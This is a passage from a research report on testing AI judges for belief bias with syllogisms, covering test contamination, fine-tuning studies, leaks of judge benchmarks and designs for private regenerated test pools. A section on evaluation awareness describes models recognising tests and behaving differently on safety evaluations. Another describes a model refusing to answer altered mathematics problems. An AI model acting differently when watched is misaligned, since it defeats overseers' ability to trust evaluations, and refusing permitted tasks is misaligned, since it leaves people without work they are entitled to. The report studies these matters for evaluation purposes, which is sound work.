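| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

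On MuSR, accuracy rose to about 87% on both halves, so nearly all of the gain came from practice. This is probably because a program builds every mystery from the same elements, such as means, motive and opportunity, and a model can learn to look for them. Training on texts that resembled the mysteries but did not duplicate them left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so the topic alone did not cause the gain. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since a stronger teacher model produced larger gains.

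The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to new items from the same test but not to related tests. For MuSR, the evidence that the gains don't extend to related tests is weak. The related test was a set of detective puzzles on which random guessing would score about 24%, and Olmo 3 scored only 28% before training, so it may have been too poor at the puzzles for any broader improvement to show.

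The results were different on ZebraLogic, where exact copies helped on both halves but semantic duplicates hardly helped. One version of the duplicates, with shuffled clues, changed categories and paraphrased text, lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers suspect that so many changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. The model had also trained on about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment, which makes all these figures harder to interpret.

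On MBPP, training on exact copies mainly produced recall, raising accuracy by 17 points on the trained half and 2 points on the other. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 9 points on the trained half, 7 on the other, and 12 on the related programming test. Practice on rewritten items seems to have taught the model something about programming in general, which contradicts the shallow pattern.

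In a further experiment, the researchers used a duplication rate closer to what they had found in real data. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

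This level of exposure is realistic for a single mystery but not for the whole test. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, but the search had found none in Olmo 3's real data. Belief-bias syllogisms probably make up much less than 5% of any developer's data, unless the developer generates them for training.

### What practice could do to a syllogism test

By the study's criterion, two syllogisms of the same form are semantic duplicates even if they are about different subjects. A model that has learned to solve the valid argument about cigarettes can solve the one about matches, because only the class names differ. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, have published a program that generates examples of all 256 forms, so the form of a new test syllogism is already public even if its wording is kept secret.

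This is an inference from other tests, and the ZebraLogic result is a reason for caution. Still, syllogisms are much shorter and more uniform than logic-grid puzzles, so practice should carry over more easily. The table shows how different kinds of learning would affect a judge whose true bias gap is 30 points.

| What the judge learned | Gap on leaked syllogisms | Gap on fresh syllogisms | Gap on ordinary arguments |
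|---|---|---|---|
| The labels of the leaked items | Small | 30 | 30 |
| Which forms are valid | Small | Small | About 30 |
| To ignore belief when assessing reasoning | Small | Small | Small |

Comparing a judge's performance on published and fresh syllogisms could not show whether it knew the valid forms or had learned to ignore how believable a conclusion is. Someone choosing a judge for essays or legal briefs needs to know which.

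### Fine-tuning on nonsense syllogisms

The most careful experiment on syllogisms is in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*. The researchers gave models two premises and nine options: eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". For training, they filled the 64 possible pairs of premises with invented words. Each pass through the training data used one example of every pair, with new words. The models therefore could not learn anything about believable conclusions or memorize items that would later be in the test.

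The test used real classes, such as siameses, cats and felines. The table gives results for LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from 2024. In the middle column, the prompt contained five solved examples of the same form, but the model had no extra training.

| Type of item | Before training | With five examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 70.7% | 77.2% | 94.9% |
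| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 52.6% | 73.1% | 99.4% |
| No valid conclusion | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.1% |

Fine-tuning on nonsense items removed the content effect on arguments with real words. Before training, the model was 18 points more accurate on valid arguments when the conclusion was believable than when it was unbelievable. Afterward, it was 4 points more accurate when the conclusion was unbelievable, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

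The researchers wrote unbelievable items only for valid forms, so the data can't show the full bias gap. But the items with no valid conclusion were a fair test of the most common error, because their options included true statements such as "all siameses are felines". The fine-tuned model almost always rejected these and chose "nothing follows".

Fine-tuning raised the overall score of a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, on the believable items from 14% to 93%. This accuracy is misleading because 74% of the model's answers contradicted themselves, usually by choosing "nothing follows" along with a conclusion. Such answers could still count as correct because the scoring required only one correct option. LLaMA-3 8B contradicted itself in 0.3% of its answers.

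### Competition systems trained on syllogisms

Several teams in the SemEval competition also deliberately trained models on similar items. Shaikh and colleagues used mDeBERTa-v3, a small model that classifies text but can't generate it. Their program took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies such as car, vehicle and artifact. Plausible examples followed the hierarchy, while implausible ones combined unrelated nouns. Other examples used gibberish or symbols. With the official training data, the team had about 23,500 examples for the main English task.

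The model scored 100% on that task with no content effect, even without the team's special training methods, one of which penalized differences in the model's confidence between the four combinations of validity and plausibility. In the twelve-language version, ordinary training gave 91% accuracy and a content effect of 8.3 points, and the system reached 100% only with the penalty and extra data. When the task combined twelve languages with irrelevant premises, the team's official result was 89% accuracy and a content effect of 2.9 points.

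Other teams' fine-tuned models did well but kept some content effect. Li and colleagues reported a content effect of 2.15 points for theirs. In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, changes to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning. Their best system combined fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions with an optimized prompt, and scored 31.2 on items held back from training.

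That score is less poor than it looks. Kartáč and colleagues give the competition's final formula, which is gentler than the plain ratio on the task site:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If Chowdhury and colleagues used the same formula, a model with 95% accuracy and a content effect of about 7 points would score 31. Near the top of the scale, a small change in a model's answers can change its score greatly. Li and colleagues describe a commercial model that made one error on the main test, which gave it 99.48% accuracy and a score of 57.7. When they replaced its answer on a single item with their own model's answer, the score rose to 100.

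The test also leaves strong models little room to improve. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found that Gemini 3 Flash, without further training, scored 98.4% with a content effect of 2.1. An unbiased model of similar accuracy would show about that much by chance, according to the estimate in the first section. They then had the model rewrite each argument in a standard form and looked the form up in a table, much as Fu and colleagues did. This method scored 100% with no content effect, so a perfect score doesn't require a general ability to separate logic from belief.

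### Generators in public training collections

A judge may have been trained on generated syllogisms even if its developer never meant to prepare it for a belief-bias test. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and syllogisms are well suited to this because the program can look up the answers in the table of valid forms.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, in areas including algebra, games and logic. The programs can produce practically unlimited training data at adjustable difficulty. *SynLogic* (2025) describes another public collection, devoted to logic problems. Anyone vetting a judge can search the public code of such collections for a syllogism generator. Finding one would show that practice material was available, but not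 that the judge's developer had used it. Shaikh and colleagues' generator is already public and works in twelve languages.

This kind of training may teach more than the format of a test. *SynLogic* reports that its model beat a comparable DeepSeek model by 6 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks, and that mixing the logic problems with mathematics and programming improved generalization. However, these results concern questions with fixed answers and don't measure how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's answers.

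### Validity or the format of the test

A model that does well after training on syllogisms may have learned what makes an argument valid, or only how to match a few patterns to the right answer. The nonsense-word experiment gives some support to the first explanation, because the trained model was almost perfect on syllogisms with real words, where associations from earlier training could have misled it.

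The same study also used longer arguments as a harder test, replacing a premise such as "all A are B" with a chain such as "all A are C" and "all C are B". These items used invented words, so they tested logic and not belief.

| LLaMA-3 8B | Two premises | Three premises | Four premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 40% | 32% |
| After fine-tuning on two premises | 99% | 94% | 85% |

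The researchers take the decline after fine-tuning as a sign that the model may rely on sophisticated pattern matching. But without fine-tuning, the model declined by about as many points from a much lower start, and the fine-tuned model still solved 85% of problems of a length that was not in its training data. This looks like partial transfer. Pythia did worse, falling from 83% to 54%.

Bernardi, one of the study's researchers, applies a stricter standard for formal reasoning in her slides, *Syllogistic Reasoning*. It requires, among other things, that a model never give contradictory answers and that it find every equivalent conclusion. She concludes that the fine-tuned models "do not generalize systematically" by this standard. This is a fair assessment of whether they reason like a logician, but a model could fail to meet the standard and still be free of belief bias.

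None of these experiments tested the trained models on ordinary arguments, the test that would matter most for a judge. The 1983 newspaper-style passages would be a good intermediate step. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on generated syllogisms and compare its bias gap on the passages with that of an unmodified copy.

Arguments with "if" would be a further test, because they have definite answers but fall outside the 256 forms. One example is "If a medicine is dangerous, doctors avoid prescribing it to children. Doctors avoid prescribing thalidomide to children. So thalidomide is dangerous." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since doctors might avoid prescribing a medicine to children for other reasons. If the fine-tuned copy rejected invalid arguments like this one more often than the other copy, while still accepting valid ones with believable conclusions, it would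 have learned more than a list of syllogisms.

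## What has been observed in AI judges

Most of the evidence so far comes from models answering test questions, whereas a judge usually scores a long answer written by someone else, often with a marking scheme or a reference answer beside it. Deciding whether a syllogism is valid is already a simple form of judging, so the positive bias gap that Poddar and colleagues found in 12 of 14 models is relevant, but it doesn't show how those models would mark an essay.

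No published study appears to have used published belief-bias syllogisms to choose a judge. Nobody has documented a leak hiding a judge's bias, but it is a risk for anyone who adopts the method. Several studies examine whether judges' beliefs affect their verdicts, but none measures a bias gap.

### Judges that disagree with the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence of a content effect in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges a factual question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so that following the instructions meant accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one. Both cases require simple matching, and only the judge's beliefs make the second harder.

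The table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Half the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that gave every candidate the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
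| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the wrong reference. Llama must also have made the opposite error, because it scored below the 50% it would have got by rejecting every candidate. Its score implies that it accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference but matched the original answer.

Some of these judges may have treated the reference as a mistake, which would be sensible in ordinary life. Random references, which were sometimes absurd, caused a larger drop than plausible wrong ones. But the drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a wrong answer that the judge itself had given earlier, so the drop seems to depend on conflict with the judge's beliefs.

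Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness affects all the judges and does not go away with size. This overstates the problem for GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did far better than the standard version, although prompting judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

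Marking a worked solution is closer to judging an argument. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems and had experts check both the final answer and the derivation. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one, a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for circumference and gets the correct answer, 4π, by luck. Such a solution resembles an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, especially because the judge also sees a reference answer that confirms the result.

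Eight judges had to spot these lucky guesses, and their accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 45.9%. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, was right about 82% of the time over the whole benchmark.

These figures exaggerate how often judges miss faulty reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had given mixed verdicts over eight attempts, so a middling score for that model partly reflects how the solutions were selected. They also instructed general-purpose models to presume that a derivation was correct unless they found a fundamental error. CompassVerifier, which scored lowest, was designed to compare final answers. There is no matching figure for faulty derivations that end in a wrong answer, so we can't tell how much the correct answer swayed the judges and how much they just missed the errors.

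Research on mathematical proofs has the same gap. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and tested how well 20 models graded them. Two human experts agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the experts. However, the 48 hand-made solutions do not vary in whether the conclusion is true. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grader tended to reward polished structure and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions the proof depended on. Even so, the grader's scores were more than one point too low about as often as they were more than one point too high (12.2% of cases against 10.8%).

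*LogicGraph* (2026) describes the failure that most resembles belief bias. In a step-by-step derivation, a model concluded from two facts that something was "controlled", but left out the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. The paper presents this as a systematic preference for plausibility over logic, but bases that claim on a worked example rather than a measured rate.

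Judges also respond to cues unrelated to the conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, yet lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 after a false message from an "expert". A test of belief bias needs to keep such cues constant.

### The RewardBench overlap

RewardBench, a test for AI judges, has a documented leak, though it is not made of syllogisms. It tests reward models, which score answers and which developers use to train other models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model must score the better answer higher.

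In October 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard, and a smaller Skywork model ranked seventh. In *Skywork-Reward*, their report on the models, the developers Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) say the RewardBench team told them that the benchmark might overlap with their training data, about 82,000 pairs of answers labelled to show which was preferred.

Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, published the search script and the results in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script looks for runs of 7 to 13 words that appear in both a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, including 233 from a mathematics set and 297 from programming sets in six languages. Each language has between 44 and 53 matches, so the programming matches probably represent about fifty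 problems in six versions.

Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a collection whose creators gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let it write the user's request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which Llama then reproduced. He also notes that some RewardBench prompts had originally come from popular training sets. Syllogisms could likewise reach a judge through another model's output, even if the judge's developer never downloaded a test file.

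Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that matched | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| Score of the 8-billion-parameter model | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Score of the 27-billion-parameter model | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both scores went up after the pairs were removed. Liu and colleagues point out that removing genuinely leaked data should have lowered the scores, and they suggest that the preferences in many of these pairs differed from RewardBench's. This is possible because the search compared only prompts, and a separate reward model had chosen the preferred answers in Magpie Ultra. The training data therefore did not necessarily contain RewardBench's labels.

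The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two-thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match. Liu and colleagues do report nearly identical scores after removing every match, which strengthens the comparison. But they used a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training and mention no such step for the first, so the small rise may be unrelated to the overlap. The episode does show that you can't tell from the number of matches how much a leak changed a judge's score, or even whether it raised or lowered it.

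A later Skywork model came under a different suspicion, that it had been fitted to JudgeBench, another public test for judges. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang edited 154 JudgeBench questions. The questions included an instruction for the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is right. The newest Skywork model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four related models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The extra loss amounts to about a dozen questions. Wang calls the result possible but not definitive evidence of fitting to the test.

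### How well models recognise a test

A judge can notice that an item is part of a test without having seen it before. The best recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They collected 746 transcripts of conversations with AI models, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which was which. For each transcript, a model answered up to five yes-or-no questions chosen because they worked well for that model, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

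The researchers report the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 in an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts.

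Part of this success comes from clues that have little to do with testing. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. On the same two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said the motive was to measure performance, but usually identified the transcripts as tests when asked about their origin.

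Other studies looked inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with values above 0.7 on the same scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their figures for how well models spot a test when asked as an upper limit on how well they notice one unprompted. They cite a rise from 20% to 80%, over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested, a figure from Anthropic's 2025 system card. They also cite studies, including the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering a model's internal signals of recognising a test changed its behaviour on safety tests, so recognition can affect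 behaviour at least in that setting.

None of these observations involve syllogisms. A bare syllogism looks much more like an exam question than a normal chatbot message, and models would probably recognise it easily. The best evidence would be a transcript in which a judge's output names the puzzle or describes the believable conclusion as a trap. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe more general examples, such as a Claude 3 Opus response suggesting that an odd sentence might be there "to test if I was paying attention".

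### Why recognition matters without a remembered answer

Suppose a judge has never seen a particular invalid syllogism, but its three short lines ending in "so" prompt the judge to check the logical form, and it correctly rejects the argument. The same judge then reads a 900-word opinion column that makes the same inference in its sixth paragraph, between an anecdote and a statistic. Nothing in the column prompts a check and the conclusion sounds right, so the judge gives the reasoning full marks. Its score on the syllogism was accurate but poorly predicted how well it would evaluate reasoning in ordinary prose.

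A judge that recognises the test format may answer more carefully, but it cannot tell from the format whether a new argument is valid. If it does well on all four combinations of validity and believability, it must be able to separate the two, at least on such a test. A judge that fails on bare syllogisms is a bad choice for longer texts. One that passes might do well on them if its instructions tell it to write out the premises of each argument first.

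How often an AI judge checks an argument's validity without being asked is unknown. A judge with a perfect score on bare syllogisms might check every argument it reads, or only those that look like logic exercises.

### A check with embedded inferences

A tester can tell those judges apart by putting the same inference in a bare syllogism and in ordinary prose. No such check seems to have been published for judges, but two studies supply parts of it. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) expresses one logical form in several wordings and computes the correct answers exactly. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and models rate the logic of ordinary comments, some of which contained fallacies such as hasty generalisation. Whether a comment contains such a fallacy is partly a matter of opinion, but a syllogism inside a comment still has a definite answer.

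Here is an example with an invalid argument and a believable conclusion:

> The surveyor visited Mill Lane twice this spring. Every house that flooded in February is old. She also found damp walls in some of the old houses, where residents complained of mould. Some of the flooded houses therefore have damp walls, and the council should pay to dry them out before winter.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the damp houses might be old ones that never flooded. The other three versions change one or both premises, and those with an unbelievable conclusion change the conclusion too.

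| | Some flooded houses have damp walls | Some flooded houses have never let in water |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every old house flooded. Some old houses have damp walls. | Every old house flooded. Some old houses have never let in water. |
| Invalid | Every flooded house is old. Some old houses have damp walls. | Every flooded house is old. Some old houses have never let in water. |

There is a difficulty with the question. In everyday terms, the surveyor's inference is a decent guess, and a judge that gives it a good mark has not clearly made a mistake. Asking whether the conclusion *must* be true removes the doubt, but it also makes the passage look like a test. The tester can deal with this by using three formats:

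1. The bare syllogism, with the question whether the conclusion must be true.
2. The passage, with the same question.
3. The passage, with an ordinary request to mark its reasoning out of ten.

A larger bias gap in the second format than in the first would mean that the prose itself makes the judge rely more on belief. The third format has no right or wrong marks, but the tester can still compare the marks given to different versions. A judge that assesses reasoning should mark the invalid versions lower and should not give higher marks just because the conclusion is believable. If it manages the second format but fails the third, it can assess reasoning but does not do so unprompted.

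All the items should be new, so that remembered labels can't explain the difference. The request should not mention fallacies, since naming the fallacy can change the answers. Long passages are harder to read correctly, so the tester should ask the judge in a separate conversation to list the premises and conclusion, and should analyse any misread passages separately. In another conversation, the tester can ask whether the passage seems to come from a test, using questions like those in *EvalDetectBench*. If the difference is larger on passages that the judge takes for real letters, recognition of the test is a likely reason, though those passages may differ in other ways.

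## Private item pools that are regenerated over time

New items stop being new once somebody else has a copy. A tester who wants to compare judges this year and again next year therefore needs a private pool and a routine for replacing its items. Nobody appears to have described such a system for belief-bias syllogisms, but researchers have built most of the parts for other tests.

### Building the pool

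1. Choose the logical forms, with equal numbers of items in the four combinations of validity and believability.
2. Fill the forms with real-world classes.
3. Have people rate the conclusions for believability, and drop those near the middle of the scale.
4. Vary the wording in the same way in all four combinations.
5. Check the finished items with a logic program.
6. Remove any that resemble published items.
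7. Fix the answers before any judge sees the items.

A careless choice of syllogism forms can give away answers. Using only the fifteen undisputed forms for the valid items avoids the disagreement over conventions, but six of them have "some are not" conclusions and only one has an "all" conclusion. If the tester picked invalid forms at random, about a quarter would have "all" conclusions, and a judge could gain marks by rejecting every argument with an "all" conclusion. The invalid forms should therefore have the same mix of conclusions as the valid ones.

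Evans and colleagues gave a valid and an invalid argument the same conclusion, so that both conclusions were equally believable. Pairing arguments this way also halves the number of conclusions to rate. A pool of 1,000 items needs only 500 conclusions, and rating each one 20 times would take 100 people rating 100 conclusions apiece. The raters should see the conclusions without the premises so that they can't reconstruct the items. Other raters should check the premises, because an absurd premise could affect a judge's answer whatever the conclusion.

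*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) provides a precedent for generating content that agrees or conflicts with common knowledge. Its public generator, PrOntoQA, places questions in three kinds of world, each a small hierarchy of classes such as cats, carnivores and mammals. The true worlds come from three hand-written hierarchies that match reality. The false worlds arrange real class names at random, producing statements such as "All mammals are cats". The invented worlds use made-up names such as "wumpus". The program then introduces an individual, say Fae the cat, and asks whether a statement about Fae is true, which takes one, three or five steps to work out.

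Saparov and He ran 400 examples for each combination of settings. OpenAI's InstructGPT did much better in the true worlds than in the other two, apparently because it could skip steps it had already learned.

PrOntoQA is not a belief-bias test. Its premises always prove or disprove the conclusion, so it has no equivalent of a believable conclusion that doesn't follow. It also applies "true" and "false" to the whole world, including the premises, rather than to the conclusion alone. Shuffling real names is very likely, but not certain, to produce a falsehood, and the result is often more absurd than the falsehoods in the 1983 experiments. A pool could borrow the method, but it would still need the human ratings.

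The logic program can be simple. Three classes divide things into eight kinds, according to which classes they belong to. Each kind may or may not exist, which makes 256 possible worlds. The program searches for a world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the argument is valid. For the traditional reading, the program skips worlds in which any class is empty.

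The program should check the final wording as well as the template, because rewriting an item can change its logic. PrOntoQA's sentences follow a small fixed grammar, so a program can turn them back into formulas. With freer prose, two people would have to write the formulas independently. If a language model does the rewriting, it should run on the tester's own computers so that the items aren't sent to anyone else before their first use.

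In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible rule for excluding near-copies. They rewrote problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and discarded any version whose word counts were more than 0.85 similar to the original's, on a scale up to 1. This rule would remove a copy of the 16-word cigarette argument with one class name replaced (similarity 0.875) but keep a copy with two replaced (0.75). A stricter rule for syllogisms would drop any item that shares two of its three classes, or close synonyms of them, with a published item.

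Singh and colleagues also filtered out many problems that three reference models all solved. A belief-bias pool should not use this filter, because it would remove far more congruent items than incongruent ones. The accuracy gap between the remaining congruent and incongruent items would then be a poor measure of belief bias.

### How items become exposed

To test a judge that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send that company every item. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, warn that questions used to test one model could end up in the training data of another model from the same developer. Withholding the answer key gives little protection with syllogisms. A contract that requires the company to delete the items lowers the risk, though the tester can't easily verify the deletion. Running the judge on the tester's own machines avoids the problem.

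Reusing test items can expose them even if nobody leaks a file. In 1994 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) offered the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for American graduate schools, on paper and by computer. The paper version ran four times a year with different questions each time. The computer version ran almost every day, and ETS reused some questions from one day to the next. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, had 20 employees each take the computer version once and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) that they collected 70% to 80% of the questions within a few weeks. ETS halted the computer test for the last week of December and planned to resume on 3 January, giving each question to a smaller share of candidates.

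The employees did not need remarkable memories. If each had brought back a random 7% of the questions, the 20 of them together would have had about 77%. ETS sued, and Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again. (Viadero puts the number of test-takers at 22.)

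The problem returned when students in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted memorised GRE questions online and greatly improved their scores, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). The South China Morning Post reported that ETS then withdrew the computer version of the test in those places and Hong Kong. Reusing questions is even riskier with language models, because one run of a test can put every question in a company's logs.

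### Rounds and repeated items

Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring some of a test's questions in every round, publishing them and never using them for scoring again. The schedule below applies this to a pool with 1,000 items in use at a time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Items repeated from the round before | – | 200 | 200 |
| Items published afterwards | 800 | 800 | 800 |
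| Items kept secret for the next round | 200 | 200 | 200 |

No item appears in more than two rounds. The tester runs all the judges within a few days, so no developer has time to train on the items between tests. Retired files should carry a canary string. A tester who only wants to find the best of several current judges can stop after one round, since the judges have all answered the same items.

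Comparisons between rounds are harder because the items differ. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the usual solution in educational testing, which is to repeat some items, called anchors, and assume that their difficulty stays constant. In the simplest statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the judge's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

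P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Fixing *d* for the anchors puts both rounds on one scale. Tracking belief bias would require separate values of *a* for each judge on congruent and incongruent items.

Suppose a judge had a gap of 20 points in the first round, and its successor has a gap of 12 points on the new items in the second. If the successor's gap on the 200 repeated items is still 20 points, the judge has probably not improved, and the new items provoke less bias.

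Suppose the developer trained the successor on the repeated items and it recalls 80% of their labels. Its gap on those items falls to 4 points. The calculation then shows a 16-point improvement and makes the new items look unusually difficult, although the judge is as biased as before. A leak of the repeated items would distort the results for the whole round. These items are also the most exposed in the pool, because every developer has had them since the previous round.

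A tester can look for leakage of repeated items by checking whether one developer's judges improve much more on those items than on new ones. This check is weak for a single judge because, with 200 repeated items and 90% accuracy, the belief-bias gap on them has a standard error of about 4 points. Statistical filters may not help either. The method in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes anchor items whose difficulty estimates have not settled, but a leaked item's estimate could be stable.

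Reusing the same models in both rounds is safer than reusing items. The tester keeps several open models unchanged on private machines and runs them on every item in both rounds. The models can't learn from the first round, so any change in their gaps must come from the items or from chance. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) similarly links parts of a benchmark by having the same models answer every item.

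However, this takes more than two or three models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined links between versions of other benchmarks and estimated that detecting a 10% departure would require about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, even under favourable assumptions. Old open models may also respond to new items differently from the judges the tester cares about.

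### What renewed and withheld tests have found

Several existing tests renew or withhold their questions, though none of those described here tests belief bias. LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Each update replaces about a sixth of its roughly 1,000 questions, and the new ones stay private for a month. LiveBench has grown since its launch, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind leaderboard claims, analysed results from 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories.

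White and colleagues found that model rankings hardly changed over LiveBench's first two updates, with correlations above 0.997, but this is weak evidence of stability because roughly nine in ten questions were the same each time. The average score of models present throughout fell by about 1.2%. Some of that drop could come from removing leaked questions, but White and colleagues prefer to replace the easiest tasks, which would also lower scores. LiveBench shows that a small team can keep renewing a test, but not how much contamination the renewal removes.

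*GSM-Symbolic* is closer to a regenerated pool. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation.

They also emphasised how much a model's accuracy varied among the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But each set had only 100 questions, and for a model that is right 85% of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of about 16 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

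Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. They concluded that only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

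Singh and colleagues tested more recent models. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with its score on the original GSM8K questions, first on GSM-Symbolic and then on a version that also changed the story in each problem.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic with new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
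| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 7.3 |

The larger losses in the last column are poor evidence of memorisation, because the filter described earlier removed many of the easier problems. With the strictest filter, the average drop on the combined versions reached about 28%.

Two other studies from 2026 also suggest that strong models depend little on exact wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 GSM8K questions and found that the stronger models handled most changes in wording and format. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, and accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused to answer. A belief-bias test should therefore count refusals separately from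 wrong answers.

There is better evidence of overfitting in some older models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM1k, a new set of questions written to match GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored up to 13% lower on it than on GSM8K.

A small loss of overall accuracy could matter for belief bias. Suppose half the syllogisms in each set were incongruent, and a judge scored 2 points lower on fresh syllogisms than on published ones. If all the extra errors were on incongruent items, the gap between its accuracy on congruent and incongruent items would be 4 points wider.

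### How many items a round needs

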